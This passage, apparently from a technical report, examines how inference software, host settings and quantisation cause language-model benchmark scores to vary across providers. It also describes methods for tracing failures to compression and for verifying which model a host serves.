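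Software alone can produce a larger gap than that. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer ran the published Kimi K2 weights on vLLM, a widely used inference engine. On Moonshot's test, the company's own API made nearly 1,300 valid tool calls, and the vLLM version made 218. The engineer found three faults:

- vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply.
- The chat template turned empty messages into stray text.
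- vLLM discarded tool calls whose identifiers had an unexpected format.

Correcting the prompts and the template raised the number of valid calls to about 1,000 without changing the weights. Even then, 24% of attempted calls failed, some because the model called tools that were not listed in the request. Moonshot's API prevents such calls with a filter and also tidies the identifiers in earlier messages. A host can therefore score below Moonshot on Moonshot's test even if it serves exactly the same weights.

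Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* also points to causes other than compression, attributing many of the odd benchmark scores that users reported to incorrect sampling settings. It reports widespread differences between hosts too, but does not estimate how many came from quantisation. Moonshot's newer test suite includes long mathematics problems because the company believes short benchmarks hide damage from quantisation, which is plausible if small errors accumulate over many steps.

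OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b showed a similar spread soon after its release in August 2025. Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models, ran it on several hosts. The results varied most on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, even after 32 runs per host (discussed in Willison, 2025, *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*). Durner reports in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* that Amazon Bedrock scored 6.3 points below the leading host on GPQA Diamond and 10% below on AIME, but adds that later reports gave higher accuracies.

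A year later, Artificial Analysis (2026) began publishing an index of how closely each host matches a reference copy that the company runs itself. The index weights tool use, hard academic questions and recall from long documents equally. In late 2026, the company's *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed 15 hosts, with scores from 78% of the reference for Google Vertex to 104% for Amazon Bedrock, which was no longer behind. Ten of the 15 came close to the reference, scoring between 97% and 104%.

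The lower scores often had practical explanations. Some gpt-oss endpoints scored 22% on the tool-use test, compared with 37% for the reference, and Artificial Analysis traced such gaps to how hosts read and format tool calls. Other endpoints produced far less reasoning at the same requested setting. For GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, the tightest limits on answer length cut scores on hard academic questions to half the reference score or less. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference.

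A limit on answer length can easily look like a loss of robustness. If hard or unfamiliar questions need longer reasoning, the limit will cut off more of those answers and leave easy ones untouched. Accuracy would then fall on hard questions but not on easy ones, as it might after compression.

### Models released at low precision

Quantising the weights probably doesn't explain most of the spread in gpt-oss, because OpenAI released the model with most of its weights already in about 4 bits. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that OpenAI applied this precision during post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The format, MXFP4, stores each weight in 4 bits and gives each block of 32 weights a shared 8-bit scale, for an average of 4.25 bits per weight. OpenAI used it for the model's experts, which hold over 90% of the parameters. The larger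 model's file is 60.8 GiB, whereas 16-bit weights would need about 218 GiB.

Hosts therefore have much less to gain from quantising these weights further. They could still store other parts of the model or its intermediate values at lower precision, so quantisation could still contribute to the spread between hosts. The spread shows that large differences can arise even when all hosts start from the same 4-bit weights.

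Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model card for a reasoning model with a trillion parameters, describes a similar approach. Moonshot used quantisation-aware training during post-training, stored the experts' weights as 4-bit integers, and ran all its published benchmarks at that precision. Moonshot calls the resulting gain in speed "lossless", but the card gives no full-precision scores for comparison.

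Users can convert the 4-bit weights to 16 bits, but this doesn't recover the values lost in rounding. If a weight was −0.31 after training and the 4-bit file stored it as −0.35, the 16-bit copy will also contain −0.35. Comparing the two files would therefore reveal little about the effect of rounding.

The effect of compression is difficult to define for such models. The developer may have an earlier 16-bit checkpoint, but it would have had less training, which could explain any difference in robustness. An outsider can still compare the model with others that need the same memory, or measure the effect of compressing it further. The same limitation applies to the three reference copies in Artificial Analysis' index, which all run at low precision according to the *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology*. A score of 100% therefore means that a host matches a low-precision model, even if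 low precision harmed that model.

### Tracing a failure to compression

These audits cover language models on servers, not models in phones, vehicles, medical devices or robots. The experiments closest to those uses, such as Khalid and colleagues' study of medical images, relied on research datasets or simulators. None of this work documents a failure in a deployed product that an investigator traced to compression. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that such failures are rare, because they would be hard to recognise.

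Failures in service are hard to attribute to compression, partly because the original model often fails on the same input. Suppose the original detector misses 200 of 1,000 pedestrians at night, the compressed one misses 220, and both miss the same 180. Compression then caused 40 new misses and corrected 20 old ones. If an investigator picked one of the compressed detector's 220 misses at random, there would be an 82% chance that the original had missed that person too.

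Compression also tends to come with other changes, such as a new chip, different image resizing or a new inference engine. Bukhari and colleagues found that the engine alone can change a robot policy's results. A user could also easily have blamed quantisation for a bug that Karvonen and colleagues describe in Anthropic's service. The bug stopped the model from choosing the most likely tokens, put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts, and went undetected for weeks.

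The system may also change after a failure, so an investigator who repeats the request months later may be testing different software or weights. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored endpoints' token probabilities and detected three changes in a DeepSeek model on Fireworks between June and December 2025, and three in a Hermes model on Nebius between August and October.

To determine whether compression caused a failure, the operator would need to keep the exact input that reached the model, the output, the compressed model's file, the software version and any random seed. The operator could then run the original model on the same input, with the same software and settings. If the original usually succeeds where the compressed model usually fails, compression is the likely cause. Each model would need to be run several times if it chooses its answers partly at random.

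Testing whether compression does more harm under distribution shift requires running the original and compressed models on large samples of both familiar and shifted inputs with known correct answers, because a single failure doesn't show whether the harm is greater under shift.

| Logged inputs | Only the original is right | Only the compressed model is right | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 by day | 90 | 60 | 0.3 points |
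| 10,000 by night | 400 | 250 | 1.5 points |

Compression lowers accuracy by 1.2 points more at night than by day, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 1.8 points. Inputs that the original and compressed models both get right or both get wrong don't affect the drop in accuracy. If the deployed system also uses a new inference engine, running both models on both engines would separate the engine's effect from compression's.

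Users of a hosted model can test the host's answers against a trusted copy without having the host's weights. Karvonen and colleagues propose running the prompt and the host's answer through the copy and checking, at each position, which token it would have produced with the same random seed. When the host runs the specified model, more than 98% of tokens match. After 300 tokens, the method separated 4-bit models from correct ones almost perfectly. It needs no shared seed if the host always picks the most likely token, so users can already apply it to many open-weight endpoints. It also detects other faults, such as a wrong temperature, so a mismatch alone doesn't identify quantisation. Checking the same answers against both a 16-bit and a 4-bit copy would help show which one the host was running.
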